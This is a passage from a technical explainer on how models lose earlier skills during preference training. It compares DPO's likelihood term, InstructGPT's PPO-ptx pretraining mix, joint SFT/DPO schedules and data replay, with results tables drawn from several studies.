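DPO's push up on the chosen response, its push down on the rejected one, and the likelihood term all changed the weights. Most of the margin came from the rejected responses, but this doesn't mean that pushing them down caused the routing errors. The likelihood term could have limited the damage by keeping the probability of the chosen text steady, or added to it by strongly training the model to write 200-word analyses. Yuan doesn't settle the question and says the missing control is a run without the term.

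Similar damage can occur without the likelihood term. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that plain DPO lowered scores on multiple-choice common-sense questions. Some models replied with the content of an option instead of picking it, or said they didn't know. As with routing, part of the problem was that the models no longer answered in the required form.

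The filing study is also a single preprint by an independent researcher. It covers one small model and synthetic pairs whose responses are easy to tell apart, so the size of the routing loss may differ in other settings.

### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

Developers can also apply a likelihood term to text from outside the preference data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this when they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning with PPO made the model better at following instructions but worse at reading comprehension, common-sense completion and French-to-English translation. They called this loss an "alignment tax". Their remedy, PPO-ptx, maximises

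$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the usual reward minus a KL penalty. The second raises the likelihood of documents z from GPT-3's original training data. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode. This value of γ can't be reused in DPO, because the PPO loss is on a different scale.

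PPO-ptx reduced the performance declines on all the affected benchmarks. It beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, but trailed it on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2. Human labellers liked its answers about as much as those of the model whose PPO training included no pretraining text.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 100 times its default on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the reading scores still did not recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty compares the two models only on responses to the reinforcement-learning prompts, so it does not directly constrain behaviour on other tasks. DPO's reference policy has the same limitation because it enters the loss only through the responses in the pairs.

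Pretraining text also had a drawback, undoing some of PPO's improvement on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers with the standard question-and-answer prompt.

| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion | 31.2 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| 6 billion | 22.0 | 58.6 | 47.6 |
| 175 billion | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 |

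The smallest model lost the whole gain. Web text repeats many misconceptions, so training on it may preserve bad habits along with useful skills. As with chosen responses, the likelihood term's usefulness depends on the quality of the text it is applied to.

### Separate supervised data

Curated examples of the skills to be kept are a more selective choice than pretraining text. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on one dataset and SFT on another. They compared four schedules:

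- Sequential training finishes DPO before starting SFT.
- Mixing minimises a weighted sum of the two losses at every step.
- ALRIGHT picks one of the two losses at random for each step, with a fixed probability.
- MAXRIGHT picks the loss that is currently further from its best value, after weighting.

They prove that, in a simplified model, sequential training can remain a fixed distance from the best compromise however long it runs. With ALRIGHT, the distance shrinks towards zero. The three numbers in each table cell are for DPO with a weight, or share of the training, of 25%, 50% and 75%. For the win rates, GPT-4-turbo compared the trained models' responses with those in the preference dataset.

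| Schedule | MMLU (%) | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 |
| Mixing | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 |

Joint training raised the win rate by about 19 to 31 points over sequential training. But SFT came last in the sequential runs, so these results mainly show that SFT can erase what a model learned from preferences. The filing experiment concerns the opposite problem, the loss of SFT skills during later preference training. The MMLU differences are small and inconsistent in direction, so they provide little evidence about whether joint training would have preserved the routing skill.

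Training on separate data also takes more compute than adding a likelihood term on the chosen responses, because DPO already computes their log-probabilities. Mixing increased the running time by up to 58%. The alternating schedules avoided most of this increase because they usually process only one kind of data per step.

### Replaying general data during preference training

Replay means mixing examples of earlier tasks or general text into later training. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method for updating a model's factual knowledge in which half the preference-training data are general preference pairs. The average over six general benchmarks changed by 0.008 points during the preference stage, far less than the measurement error of 0.5. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of replay, and the other preference methods tested also lowered scores very little.

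The evidence that replay helps is clearer for ordinary fine-tuning. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and that a KL penalty on the replayed text works better than training the model to predict that text. The KL penalty trains the model to keep its earlier predictions, whereas the likelihood loss trains it to imitate each document, good or bad. This doesn't contradict the failure of the KL penalty in InstructGPT, because that penalty acted on the new prompts, not on replayed text.

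*Thomson* (2026) found that SFT quickly degraded its model's general abilities even with general replay data in the mixture, while DPO tended to do much less harm. *CapTrack* (2026) also finds DPO more conservative than instruction fine-tuning at the same data size and training settings. A strong likelihood term makes DPO more like SFT, so it could bring back some of the forgetting that DPO avoids, although neither comparison tests the combined loss.

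Preferences learned earlier can also fade. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a model trained with DPO first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness lost about 24% of its margin on the harmlessness pairs. A likelihood term on the helpfulness pairs would not directly address this, but replaying some harmlessness pairs would.

The filing study's fine-tuning set includes 130 routing examples that could be replayed during the preference stage for a more direct test. Running that stage with and without replay, and with and without the likelihood term on the chosen responses, would show how much each affects the routing loss.
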